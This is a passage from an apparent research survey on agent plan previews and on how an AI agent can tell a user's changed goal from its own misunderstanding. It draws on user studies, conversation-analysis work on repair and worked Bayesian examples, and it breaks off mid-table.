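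Recent studies of people working with AI give some support to this. Kumar and colleagues found that spreadsheet users expressed more requirements after seeing the planning agent's edits than after seeing its plan, so the edits seem to have made users think of requirements that the plan hadn't. In software engineering, the reactive requests that Kim and colleagues found also arose only in response to something that happened during the work. Neither finding shows that people often abandon what they first asked for.

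## Which kinds of preview help users work out what they want?

The form of a preview seems to affect how much people learn about what they want, as it did for Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet users. An agent that needs to know how far the manager's team would travel for an offsite can ask a question, show one plan or show several. If it asks, the manager may not know the answer. One plan gives the manager a specific journey to accept or refuse, and several plans let them compare journeys, but plans take longer to read than a question.

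### Reacting to examples

Well before language models could plan, researchers studying recommender systems, which help people choose from large collections of products, compared asking people what they want with showing them options. Shopping sites usually ask people to fill in a form. In example critiquing, the system instead shows a few options and the shopper says what is wrong with them. Someone shown a laptop might say it is too heavy, even though they had not thought about weight before. The system adds this preference to its model of the shopper and uses it to choose the next examples.

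*Evaluating Preference-based Search Tools* reports a user study that compared a form against two versions of example critiquing. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) define decision accuracy as the percentage of the time that people find the option they like best. People who critiqued examples were almost three times as accurate as people who used the form, with only slightly more effort.

Examples that all fit what the shopper has already said may not bring out new preferences. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, Viappiani and colleagues therefore add options chosen for preferences the shopper might have but hasn't stated. For example, a shopper who has mentioned only price and screen size might also see an unusually light laptop. These suggestions led people to state more preferences and improved their chance of finding their favourite by up to 78 percent.

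An agent that shows a manager three hotels in Lisbon will mostly learn about the manager's taste in hotels. If it replaces one with a venue in the manager's own town, it may learn whether the manager wants to travel at all.

Choosing an offsite is harder than choosing a laptop, because there is no fixed catalogue to search. Decision accuracy also assumes that each shopper has a favourite to find. A choice would count as a success whether an example reminded the shopper of an old preference or gave them a new one.

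### A simulated user who can't answer yet

In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train language models to help users whose intent is still unformed. In their opening example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and gets one in a neutral, formal tone. The tone feels wrong, but when the assistant asks what tone they would like, they don't know. They find a very emotional version too much and a toned-down version too distant. It takes several more turns for them to realise that they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

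To train a model for such conversations, the researchers need to know what the user has worked out at each point, which real conversations don't show. They therefore use a simulated user whose possible requirements form a tree, with general ones at the top and more specific ones below. Iₜ is the set of requirements the user is aware of at turn t. The requirements they could discover next are

R(Iₜ) = {v : parent(v) ∈ Iₜ and v ∉ Iₜ}

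This means that a requirement v is within reach if the user has discovered the more general one directly above it, but not v itself. The model then gives a response, rₜ. The function φ(rₜ, v) equals 1 if the response engages v, either by asking about it explicitly or by showing something that satisfies it, and 0 if it does neither. The user's awareness grows accordingly:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {v ∈ R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, v) = 1}

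The user can state only requirements that are already in Iₜ. Suppose they want a poem and know only that it should include an animal. In the tree, "animal" leads to "pet", and "pet" leads to "cat" and "indoors". At first, only "pet" is within reach. The conversation could go like this:

1. The model asks, "What kind of animal?" The user has no answer, so nothing changes.
2. The model writes a poem about a dog. This satisfies "pet", and the user realises that they want a pet.
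3. "Cat" is now within reach, but the user can't ask for one yet. They can only say something like "maybe another type of pet?"
4. The model offers a cat, a rabbit and a parrot. The user discovers that they want a cat and can say so from then on.

Options that are related but wrong also help. Each requirement has a threshold, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1, and each such option contributes 0.25 towards it. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6 and the model offers a rabbit and a parrot. Together they contribute 0.5, which lowers the threshold to 0.1. A hamster on the next turn contributes another 0.25, which passes the threshold. "Cat" then becomes an emerging requirement, which the user can hint at but not name.

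The model earns a reward for each response, based on how many requirements the user discovers and how long the response is:

reward = (|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ|) − min(λ × max(0, n − τ), 1)

Here n is the length of the response in tokens (words or pieces of words), τ is the length at which the penalty starts, and λ sets how fast it grows. For most of the training, τ was 250 and λ was 0.001. A 450-token poem that leads the user to discover "pet" earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while one of the same length that leads to no discovery earns −0.2. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a response that produces a discovery never earns less than zero.

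The trees come from existing stories, news articles and drawings. A language model lists the detailed requirements that a work satisfies, makes them gradually more general, and arranges the results into trees. So the simulated user is gradually working out requirements that an existing work already satisfies.

### Asking, revising and offering options

Kim, Lee and colleagues used this method to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations with simulated users. The discovery score is the percentage of requirements the user discovered, excluding those that users discovered with every model or with none. The table compares the best trained version with the best alternative, which was either the original model, the same model instructed to help users discover their intent, or, for Llama, a competing model called CollabLLM.

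| Task | Llama, best alternative | Llama, trained | Qwen, best alternative | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

Training raised the score in five of the six comparisons and made no difference in the sixth, Llama on technical writing. Conversations were also up to 40 percent shorter. However, no model's final work satisfied more than 39 percent of the most specific requirements, even excluding those that no model satisfied.

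Asking users questions worked poorly in this test. Given instructions to help users discover their intent, Llama mainly asked for clarification, and its drawing score fell from 45.6 to 40.0. Qwen responded to the same instructions by offering concrete options, and its creative writing score rose from 35.2 to 39.0. CollabLLM, which its developers had trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, scored below the original Llama on all three tasks.

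This is weak evidence against questions, because the simulated users can't answer open questions about things they haven't discovered. Under the same rules, "Would you like a cat?" helps them as much as a poem about a cat. The experiment favours concrete suggestions over open questions but doesn't show whether a draft works better than a question that names an option.

The evidence is more informative about whether to show one draft or several. The original Qwen model almost always wrote a single draft and kept revising it, and it scored 35.2 on creative writing. One trained version offered options or asked questions on most turns and scored 34.9, although its responses were less than half as long. The best version moved between offering options and developing one of them, and scored 45.2. In one example, a model of this kind offered three different directions to a user who was unsure about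 a story's setting. The user realised that they wanted a cyberpunk setting, and the next draft developed it.

The advantage also appeared in a test with travel plans, although the models were trained on creative writing. The best of the trained Llama models scored 63.2 and the original scored 57.8, but the test covered only ten plans.

In the study with real people, 75 crowdworkers each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. The share who rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10 was 84 percent for the trained version, 80 percent for the original and 72 percent for the version with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained version and the original is one person out of 25. The ratings also measure satisfaction, so they can't show whether people understood their own wishes better. The comments are somewhat more relevant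 to that question. One person said that options from the version with instructions "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", while some users of the trained version found its options overwhelming or a bit standardised.

### What the simulated user can't do

Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users discover intents but never create them. The whole tree of intents exists before the conversation starts, so the model can only bring out wishes the user was already disposed to have. This assumption resembles Simonson's view that people have dormant preferences, and it leaves out preferences that depend on which options people see. The simulation also can't represent a model that steers users towards something they would not otherwise have wanted.

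The simulated users also never drop a requirement once it has joined Iₜ, so a manager who had discovered that they wanted two days in Lisbon could not give that up after seeing the fares. A model would earn no reward for telling the manager about the fares, because the reward counts only additions to Iₜ. Training this way could therefore produce an agent that is good at filling in the details of an offsite but has not learned when to show information that might lead the manager to cancel it.

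The researchers checked the 75 conversations from their user study for reversals and found genuine ones in four, or 5.3 percent. One user went from fantasy to something "grounded in reality", and another asked for free verse and then wanted it to rhyme. This is close to the share of users who changed their minds in the SWE-chat coding sessions, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent. The researchers may have missed some reversals because they read only the conversations that a language model had flagged. The participants had also just picked a topic from a list, so few of them probably had a firm goal to abandon.

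### When people edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who previewed an agent's plan for everyday tasks. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, another could check and correct each action as it happened, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, and all the tasks took place in a simulation.

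Each person did six tasks. The agent's plans for three of them were flawed and those for the other three were correct. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Task | Original plan | In the two groups that could edit |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
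| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Editing improved only the currency plan. That plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it would have missed one of them. Some participants noticed and split the step. Editing made the repair plan and all three correct plans worse. The small drop for the credit card plan was not statistically significant.

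Editing also did not help people judge when to trust a plan. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted one that was not fully correct. Trust was calibrated about half the time in every group. For the three tasks with flawed plans, it was calibrated in only 3 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the task and group, because most people trusted plans that looked sensible. People who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand and less confidence in it.

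These results are about checking plans against a fixed goal, which the researchers chose and used to score each plan. The flight task, for example, mentioned a meeting next Wednesday but asked for flights tomorrow. Participants who changed the plan to fly on Wednesday, thinking it made more sense, would have lowered its score. A real traveller who made the same edit might have been correcting a slip or changing their mind.

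Seeing actual results helped participants more in the Japan task. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out. The final result was correct for 22 or 23 percent of people who could check each action, and for only 3 to 6 percent of those who couldn't. Reading the plan more carefully wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the itineraries didn't exist yet. Many facts that could change a user's goal can't be found in the plan for the same reason.

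People who noticed a problem during execution could not go back and change the plan. One participant wanted to be able to "plan, test, observe, back to planning".

### Planning and acting in turns

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way, a document editor for researchers with an agent that can search and summarise scientific papers. The agent offers a few plans, and the user picks one and edits it. The user can assign each step to the agent or to themselves, and can run the steps one at a time or all together. They can also correct the result of a step, for instance by removing irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it. If they change a step so much that the later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces those steps.

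Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface, both running on the same underlying agent. They worked on open questions from their own projects, so the goals were theirs to change. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for chat, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ease of use did not differ significantly, and the median rating for general usefulness was 3.5 for both.

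In a study by Feng and colleagues, participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, added 12 and deleted 4. Their comments while working give some idea of why. One had wanted papers on practical interventions, got unexpected search terms, and decided to use them to "broaden my horizon". Another read the agent's summaries and then added a step to ask what to pursue next. The paper reports that participants changed their plans as they became clearer about what they wanted to explore.

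Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa for a week, and they too changed their plans in response to results. Some participants wanted to keep the steps that Cocoa had replaced, because the old results could still be useful. Feng and colleagues suggest letting plans branch. In the offsite case, the agent could save the Lisbon plan when the manager asks for a day near the office, so the manager can compare the two or return to Lisbon later.

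This is some of the best evidence that partial results help people work out what they want, but it comes mostly from participants' own accounts. The chat interface had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the effect of alternating between planning and acting from the effect of being able to edit a plan. Nobody counted how many edits changed a goal rather than adding a detail or improving the method.

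### Better tools for changing a plan

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving users more ways to edit a plan would lead to better plans. Thirteen employees of an industrial research lab used AMBIPOM, which displays a plan for several agents as a diagram of connected tasks. In one session, they could edit the diagram by hand or comment on the whole plan. In another, they could also comment on a selected part, and merge or split tasks with help from a language model.

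Participants found the diagram easier to edit with the extra tools, rating the mental effort at 3.9 on a 7-point scale, down from 4.4 with the basic tools. But they completed 71 percent of tasks correctly with the basic tools and 64 percent with the full set, and their plans were also slightly less complete with the full set. With only 13 participants, these small differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that easier editing leads to better plans.

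Ten of the 13 participants usually reviewed the plan carefully before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. Participants checked intermediate results closely at first, but later in the sessions they accepted answers that merely looked plausible. They may have been tired, since whole visits lasted between 70 and 171 minutes.

Every task had a correct answer, such as the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books, so there was no goal for participants to change. The four user studies therefore differ a good deal in what they can tell us:

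| Study | People | Who chose the goal | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Lee and colleagues | 75 | Participants, from set topics | Satisfaction and time |
| He, Demartini and Gadiraju | 248 | Researchers | Plan quality, correct results and trust |
| Feng and colleagues | 16, then 7 | Participants | Ease of steering, ease of use and usefulness |
| He, Kim and colleagues | 13 | Researchers | Plan quality, correct answers and effort |

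None of the studies tested whether one kind of preview leads more people to change their goals than another. Only Kim, Lee and colleagues counted reversals, and they did so to check an assumption. Any advice on designing previews therefore has to rely on evidence about other outcomes and some guesswork.

### How many options, and which ones

One plan is probably enough when the user has given specific instructions. When their reply is vague, several options are more likely to include something they recognise as what they want. The DiscoverLLM results support switching between one plan and several, but they don't show how many options work best.

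How the options differ probably matters more than how many there are. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that their models' options were often too similar to help. But the trained models did worse on technical writing, such as news articles, because they varied conventions that a draft has to follow. An agent planning an offsite should likewise vary what the manager may not have decided, such as distance, and keep what the manager has settled, such as the twelve guests.

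Showing several options makes unfamiliar features easier to judge, as in Hsee and colleagues' experiment with CD changers, and may reduce design fixation. Each option takes time to read, so the agent could show three short descriptions and write a full plan only for the one the user picks.

### How much detail, and which consequences

Feng and colleagues recommend matching the length of a plan to the task. Their participants liked full plans for literature reviews, where the steps are predictable. For brainstorming, a few preferred to plan one step at a time, because they couldn't tell what the next step should be until they had seen the previous result. Users given a detailed plan for an open-ended task may have to approve steps they won't want later.

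Detail can also hide the steps that matter. One participant in the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju called the plans far too detailed and doubted that people needed to see everything the agent would do. The offsite plan might contain thirty steps, but only a few, such as the flights, could change what the manager wants. The preview should show those first, with their consequences.

*Foresee* (2026) tested previews that show the consequence of a mistake in a step-by-step task such as digital painting. One participant used them to check an operation when a demonstration video moved too fast. Another didn't see how the preview related to their problem and wanted to know exactly what to change, such as a value or a selection. Others looked at the extra information only when it matched their situation or something they were unsure about.

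This suggests that an agent's preview should link each consequence to the choice that causes it. A manager who reads "Flights cost 4,800 euros, and a venue you can reach by train would save most of that" can decide whether to change the venue, whereas "Total: 8,900 euros" gives little guidance on what to do. This is an extrapolation, since *Foresee* dealt with mistakes rather than prices, and none of the four user studies compared plans with and without prices.

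A user's edit also has consequences for the rest of the plan, and He, Kim and colleagues recommend showing these before applying the edit. In a separate test without users, they had a language model revise plans for arithmetic problems. The revised plans gave the correct answer 84 percent of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only about 55 percent when it saw and rewrote just the part that needed changing, although this left the rest of the plan as it was. If the manager cuts the offsite to one day, the agent should therefore show which meals, rooms and sessions this affects, as well as the new date.

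### When to pause

The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) used a general-purpose agent to search for files and send an email. They wanted no interruptions during the search, but nearly all of them disliked that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. The study concludes that a preview matters most just before the agent carries out something it has prepared. It therefore suggests that an agent should always ask before sending an email, never ask before searching files, and ask once about changing files and remember the answer.

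A pause at that point protects users from actions they can't undo, but it may come too late to help them decide what they want. By then the agent has written the invitation, and the manager may approve it because changing the offsite would waste that work. If the agent asks too early, though, it doesn't yet know what the flights cost. The best time to ask about the destination is probably just after the agent has looked up the fares, when it has something informative to show and has done little that depends on the answer.

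Some of Cocoa's users paused for similar reasons, running one step at a time because changing an early result later would mean repeating everything after it. Others let the agent continue while they read, knowing that they could still go back. Letting it continue is reasonable when the next steps are easy to redo, as in a search for papers, but not when the next step buys twelve plane tickets.

Another kind of preview is a trial run. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that an agent could first simulate the whole task and then let the user decide whether to revise the plan or its execution. The offsite agent could find real flights, rooms and times, put them in a timetable, and stop before booking. The manager could then judge the offsite as a whole. A trial run takes more computation, though, and can't show everything, such as whether a venue will sell out before the manager replies.

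*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) offers a way to study such choices without building an agent first. Twenty people used a mock agent that a researcher operated by hand, either secretly or openly. A similar study could show some people the fares early and others just before booking, and record which of them still want to go to Lisbon.

Users can give careful attention to only a few pauses. The decline in checking that He, Kim and colleagues observed suggests that if an agent asks about every hotel room, the manager may be too tired to think carefully when it asks about the trip itself. The agent would do better to settle small, reversible details on its own, list them where the manager can find them, and save its questions for choices that are hard to reverse or that the manager may not have thought about.

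## How can an agent tell a changed goal from a misunderstanding?

When an agent pauses and the user objects, the agent has to work out whether it misunderstood the request or the user now wants something different. "No, one day, somewhere near the office" could mean either. People interpret replies like this all the time in conversation, mostly without noticing, and sociologists have used recordings to study how they do it.

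### Repair in conversation

Conversation analysts use the word "repair" for the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a repair that takes three turns. A says something, B's response shows how B understood it, and A can then correct B before anyone acts on the mistake. Like B's response, a preview shows how the agent understood the request while a misunderstanding is still easy to correct.

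Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, examined what A does in that third position. In one of his recordings, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. She tells him she doesn't mean the shelters, she means the roads, and he says "Oh!" and starts again.

Repairs of this kind have up to four parts, which nearly always come in the same order:

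1. A word that signals a repair, usually "no".
2. An acceptance of B's excuse or apology, if B took the first remark as a complaint.
3. A rejection of what B understood, such as "I don't mean the shelters".
4. The repair itself, which often begins with "I mean" and contrasts, rewords, narrows down or explains the original remark.

Any of these can be missing. When present, they deal with A's own earlier words, so Schegloff argues that the opening "no" is not really a disagreement with B.

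A speaker who has changed their mind has nothing to repair, because their earlier words were right at the time. So "No, I mean the team that works in Lisbon" is a repair, while "Actually, let's stay here" is a change of mind. The manager's reply includes "no" and some new details, but it lacks "I mean" and doesn't reject a particular reading, so it could be an incomplete repair or a plain refusal.

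The way the agent ends its preview affects how much that "no" reveals. Schegloff noticed that speakers avoid starting a repair with "no" right after a yes-or-no question, because it would sound like an answer. In his example, a host has teased her guests about dressing up, and one asks whether she doesn't recognize his uniform. She answers "Yes" before starting her repair with "No, I meant". So if a preview ends with "Shall I book this?", the manager's "no" answers that question and reveals little about the cause. A preview that ends with "This is how I understood your request" would probably get a more informative "no".

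A repair can also come long after the words it repairs. A caller to a radio show said that children in the suburbs "rob" to pass the time. A page and a half of transcript later, the host mentioned a child who robs a store, and the caller explained that he had meant things like broken windows at school. Similarly, a user who objects to the twelfth step of a plan may be objecting to how the agent understood the original request, so the agent should check more than the step the user has just read.

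Sometimes the person who misunderstood discovers the mistake. A visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she says yes and reaches for the one on her desk. He asks if she has one that hangs on the wall, and she realizes that he wants a calendar to keep. Schegloff calls this fourth position repair, and found only a handful of cases. The receptionist could see her mistake without being told, because the visitor's second question made sense only if his first had meant something else. "Somewhere near the office" could likewise prompt the agent to reread "the Lisbon team" and find its other meaning.

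### When a listener suspects a misunderstanding

McRoy and Hirst (1995), in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, turned this account into a computer program. In their main example, a mother asks Russ, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Russ thinks she is about to tell him, so he asks, "Who?" When she says she doesn't know, he realizes that she was asking him and answers.

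The program explains each remark by looking for assumptions that would make it a sensible thing to say. It first checks whether the remark is the expected reply. If not, the speaker may be introducing a new goal, challenging what the other person said or ending the conversation. The program checks for a misunderstanding only when it finds no such coherent explanation, because McRoy and Hirst think people do the same.

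Russ can conclude that he misunderstood his mother only if her new remark conflicts with what he thought she was doing earlier and her earlier words had another possible use. The second condition is also a good test for an agent, which should blame its own reading only if the request allowed a different one. "The Lisbon team" could be read another way, but it is hard to find another reading of "two-day".

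The program doesn't handle changes of mind well. A speaker can introduce a new goal only if it is compatible with what they have already expressed, and wanting one day is not compatible with wanting two. McRoy and Hirst mention that a speaker might openly acknowledge such a conflict, but their theory doesn't cover that case. The only misunderstandings it covers are mistakes about what a remark is for, such as taking a question for an announcement. In another plan-based model, from 1998, Ardissono, Boella and Damiano also compare two explanations for a remark that doesn't fit the conversation so far: a misunderstanding and a change of topic.

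A related problem is that users sometimes switch tasks without saying so. *Collaborating with Focused and Unfocused Users Under Imperfect Communication* (Lesh, Rich and Sidner, 2000) describes an agent that teaches people to run a simulated gas turbine engine. The agent asks a learner to open fuel valve one, and the learner opens valve two. Later, the agent asks for the generator, and the learner tests an alarm. After each action, the agent has to decide whether the learner is still working on the same task.

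The agent tries the possible explanations in a fixed order. It first checks whether the user is continuing as expected, then whether they have jumped to another part of the same task, then whether they have returned from an interruption, and finally whether they have started a new interruption. If nothing fits, the agent records an unknown goal and carries on. It asks a question only when two or more explanations tie at the same level.

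Lesh and colleagues compared this with a cautious agent that asks whenever an action has more than one explanation. They assumed that typical users do the expected thing 90 percent of the time and announce about half of their unexpected shifts. Under these assumptions, the cautious agent would interrupt needlessly in about 60 percent of cases, because the user is carrying on as expected but the action also has a less likely explanation. Their own agent guesses correctly in these cases. It guesses wrong when a user changes task without saying so and the action could also belong to the current task.

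These rates are assumptions, and the comparison is a calculation rather than a trial with users. The guesses would fail more often with people who shift tasks up to half the time and seldom say so. A fixed order also can't account for how strong the evidence is. An agent that always prefers "carrying on as expected" will prefer it just as much after a surprising price as after a routine confirmation.

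### Inferring a goal that can change

An agent can weigh the explanations by estimating how probable each one is. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze and asked which of several objects it was heading for. They compared people's answers with models that infer goals from movements. One model assumed a fixed goal, and another allowed the goal to change. The model with changing goals matched people's judgments better when they watched a path unfold, for example when the figure headed for one object and then turned towards another.

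The calculation for a changing goal is

P(gₜ | a₁…aₜ) ∝ P(aₜ | gₜ) × Σ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁) P(gₜ₋₁ | a₁…aₜ₋₁)

Here gₜ is the goal at step t, aₜ is the action at that step, and the sum runs over every goal the person might have had one step earlier. The term P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁) is the chance of moving from goal gₜ₋₁ to goal gₜ. If the chance of a switch is zero, the formula describes a person whose goal never changes.

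In this example with invented numbers, the manager can have only two goals: two days in Lisbon or one day locally. After reading the request, the agent is 95 percent sure the manager wants Lisbon. It assumes a 10 percent chance that seeing the plan will switch the manager from either goal to the other. The probability of the reply "No, one day, somewhere near the office" is 80 percent if the manager now wants the local day, and 2 percent if the manager still wants Lisbon and has expressed it badly.

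| What the manager wanted | Before the reply | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, and still does | 0.855 | 0.13 |
| Lisbon, and now a local day | 0.095 | 0.59 |
| A local day all along | 0.045 | 0.28 |
| A local day, and now Lisbon | 0.005 | under 0.01 |

The agent can be 87 percent sure that the manager wants a local day (0.59 + 0.28), but only 59 percent sure that this is a change. If its model didn't allow the manager to switch goals, the same reply would leave it 68 percent sure of the local day, and it would have to conclude that the manager had wanted one from the start. The assistance game has the same limitation because it keeps the human's goal fixed.

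### A robot that notices a change of recipe

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for robots that must notice a changed goal without being told. The robot helps a person cook, and the two take turns. It has 30 recipes and many of the ways to make each, but isn't told which recipe the person has in mind.

After each of the person's actions, the robot checks whether the actions it is tracking could all belong to one recipe. Because some past actions may be left over from an abandoned dish, it tracks up to three different selections of them. If at least one selection still fits a recipe, the robot assumes that the goal is unchanged; otherwise, it infers that the person has switched goals.

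The agent then decides which earlier actions still matter by discarding the most specialized ones first, until the rest fit a single recipe together with the latest action. Fetching berries is less likely to be discarded than switching on the blender, because more recipes call for berries.

The robot also chooses its own actions so that the person's next move will be informative. It gives each action a score:

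score(a) = the number of recipes still possible that action a would help with

The robot plans three moves ahead and favours high-scoring actions for itself. Suppose a smoothie, a parfait and a bowl of oatmeal are all still possible, and all of them need berries. The robot fetches the berries because that action scores 3, one point for each recipe. Neither the robot nor the person repeats an action, so as the robot uses up the shared steps, the person has to take steps that only one or two recipes need, which Ghose and colleagues call differentiating actions.

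They tested the method on all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes (30 × 29), three times each, with a simulated person who switched recipes partway through. The main comparison was with a Bayesian method by Jain and Argall, which allows for changing goals but relies on a short history of actions and waits for the person to do something revealing. The new method identified the second recipe sooner and stopped making wrong guesses earlier, whether the simulated person always acted correctly or made a mistake on 10 percent of steps. Two methods designed for fixed goals also did worse than the new method after a switch.

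In a trial with a real robot, the person started a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the switch when the person put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. When it used the Bayesian method instead, it struggled to recognize the switch until the last step. The person was one of the researchers and the trial covered one pair of recipes, so it shows only that the method can run on a real robot.

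The central test also applies to language. If the robot had guessed "salad" but the person had been making stew all along, everything the person had done would still fit one recipe, and only the guess would be wrong. If the person had really switched, no single recipe would fit everything they had done. For the offsite, the agent can ask whether one unchanged wish explains both the request and the reply. An unchanged wish could explain the place, if the team works in Lisbon, but not the length.

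The test doesn't distinguish a changed goal from a mistake. A cook who pours yogurt into the wrong container also produces a history that fits no recipe, and a manager who types "two" but means "one" creates the same problem. A history that does fit a recipe doesn't prove that the goal stayed the same, because the old and new actions may happen to belong to the same recipe, as Ghose and colleagues acknowledge. The robot has another big advantage, a complete list of the goals a person could have, which no agent planning an offsite will have.

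### Cues in the user's reply

An agent that has only a request, a plan and a reply can still use several cues. The easiest to check is whether the reply contradicts something the user stated explicitly. If it does, the agent probably didn't misread the request, and the user more likely made a slip or changed their mind. But the agent should check that the statement came from the user. If "two-day" came from a forwarded message, or from the agent's own summary of an earlier conversation, it is weaker evidence of what the manager wanted.

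An agent can also check whether the preview showed the user anything new about the point in dispute. The fares could well have changed the manager's mind about Lisbon. If the preview had only reworded the request, it would have given the manager no obvious reason to change their mind. New information is stronger evidence of a changed goal when the user's reply mentions it, as in "not at that price". A lack of new information is weaker evidence of a misunderstanding, since the manager may have heard about a budget cut from someone else in the meantime.

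The agent should also reread the request and check whether it supported the agent's interpretation. It is best to list other possible interpretations before looking at the plan again, because a plan makes the interpretation behind it seem natural. Sometimes a fact outside the conversation, such as where the team works, will settle whether the agent misunderstood.

Wording is the most tempting cue, but a rather poor one. "I meant" and "I said" sound like corrections, while "actually", "in that case" and "on second thought" sound like changes of mind. But in *Misunderstanding as a Resource in Interaction*, Robles found from recordings of everyday conversation that people sometimes treat a disagreement as a misunderstanding to avoid trouble between them. McRoy and Hirst also note that a speaker can feign a misunderstanding for social reasons. A manager who writes "I meant one day" may be politely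 reversing a decision, or trying not to look indecisive in front of colleagues who can read the thread.

The absence of a correcting word such as "no" is no better as evidence. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* reports that Italian users of a spoken dialogue system very often began a repair by repeating themselves more loudly, without saying "no". An agent that reads text can't hear the volume, but it can notice repetition. If a user repeats part of the request almost word for word, that is good evidence of a misreading, because it shows that the user still wants the same thing.

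The form of a repair reveals little about its cause. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a finding that the organization of repair is largely independent of the type of trouble that led to it. Repairs also follow a similar basic pattern around the world, according to evidence cited in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (2026). But their wording varies between languages, so an agent trained to look for "No, I mean" in English may miss repairs in other languages.

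The timing of an objection may also help. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied people who took hold of a moving robot arm to correct it. Knowing when someone stepped in, as well as where and in which direction they pushed, helped a model infer their goal from the start of the correction. It helped little with finer details of the task. Timing also depends on things other than the goal. Wang and colleagues had found earlier that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent. If a preview appears step by step, an objection made just as the fares appear is some evidence that the fares prompted it, but nobody seems to have tested this with written plans.

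### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much one cue should shift the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent considers three explanations for "one day": it misread the request, the manager made a slip, or the manager changed their mind. Omission and unformed intent don't apply, because the request gave a length. The prior is how likely each explanation is before the agent reads the reply. The likelihood is how often a reply with that cause would contradict something the user had stated explicitly.

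| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0275 | 0.14 |
| Slip | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0600 | 0.31 |
| Changed intent | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.1050 | 0.55 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.1925, gives the posterior probabilities. The contradiction makes a change of mind the most likely explanation, though it was the least likely beforehand. The priors and likelihoods are illustrative, and a developer would have to estimate real values from labelled sessions.

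The agent then has to decide whether to ask. Suppose a question costs the user 1 unit of trouble, and handling the reply under the wrong explanation costs L. If the agent acts on its best guess, which has probability p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × L

With p = 0.55, the agent has about a 45 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess carries a loss of 6, the expected loss is about 2.7, so the agent should ask. If it carries a loss of 2, the expected loss is about 0.9, so the agent should act. The break-even point is a loss of 2.2. The rule assumes that the answer will be right and that every wrong guess carries the same loss.

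The decision is fairly robust to changes in some of these numbers. For example, we could set the likelihood of a misreading to 0, on the grounds that the request plainly says "two-day". The probabilities of the other two explanations then become 0.36 and 0.64. The expected losses are 2.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the agent still asks in the first and acts in the second.

The diagnosis itself is more sensitive to the priors. Changed goals are a small minority in the logs of coding agents, so a prior of 0.15 for a change may be too high. If we lower it to 0.05 and raise the other two in proportion, the posteriors become 0.23 for a misreading, 0.51 for a slip and 0.26 for a change. A slip is now the best guess, even though the reply and the likelihoods are the same. An agent that takes its priors from programmers and applies them to people planning trips could easily make the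 wrong diagnosis.

More evidence can make a question unnecessary. Suppose that 80 percent of genuine changes follow a preview with surprising news, such as the price of the flights, but only 30 percent of misreadings and slips do. Starting from the posteriors in the table, this news raises the probability of a change from 0.55 to 0.76. If wrongly assuming a change carries a loss of 6, the expected loss falls to 1.4. The agent should still ask, but the break-even loss rises from 2.2 to 4.2. This calculation assumes that the two cues are independent once we know the cause. If surprising news mostly leads people to contradict what they said, the agent would count much of the same evidence twice.

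### When the cause makes no difference

A wrong diagnosis does harm only if it leads the agent to do the wrong thing. Many of the agent's next actions would be the same whichever explanation is true:

| Next action | Misreading | Slip | Changed intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan one day instead of two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
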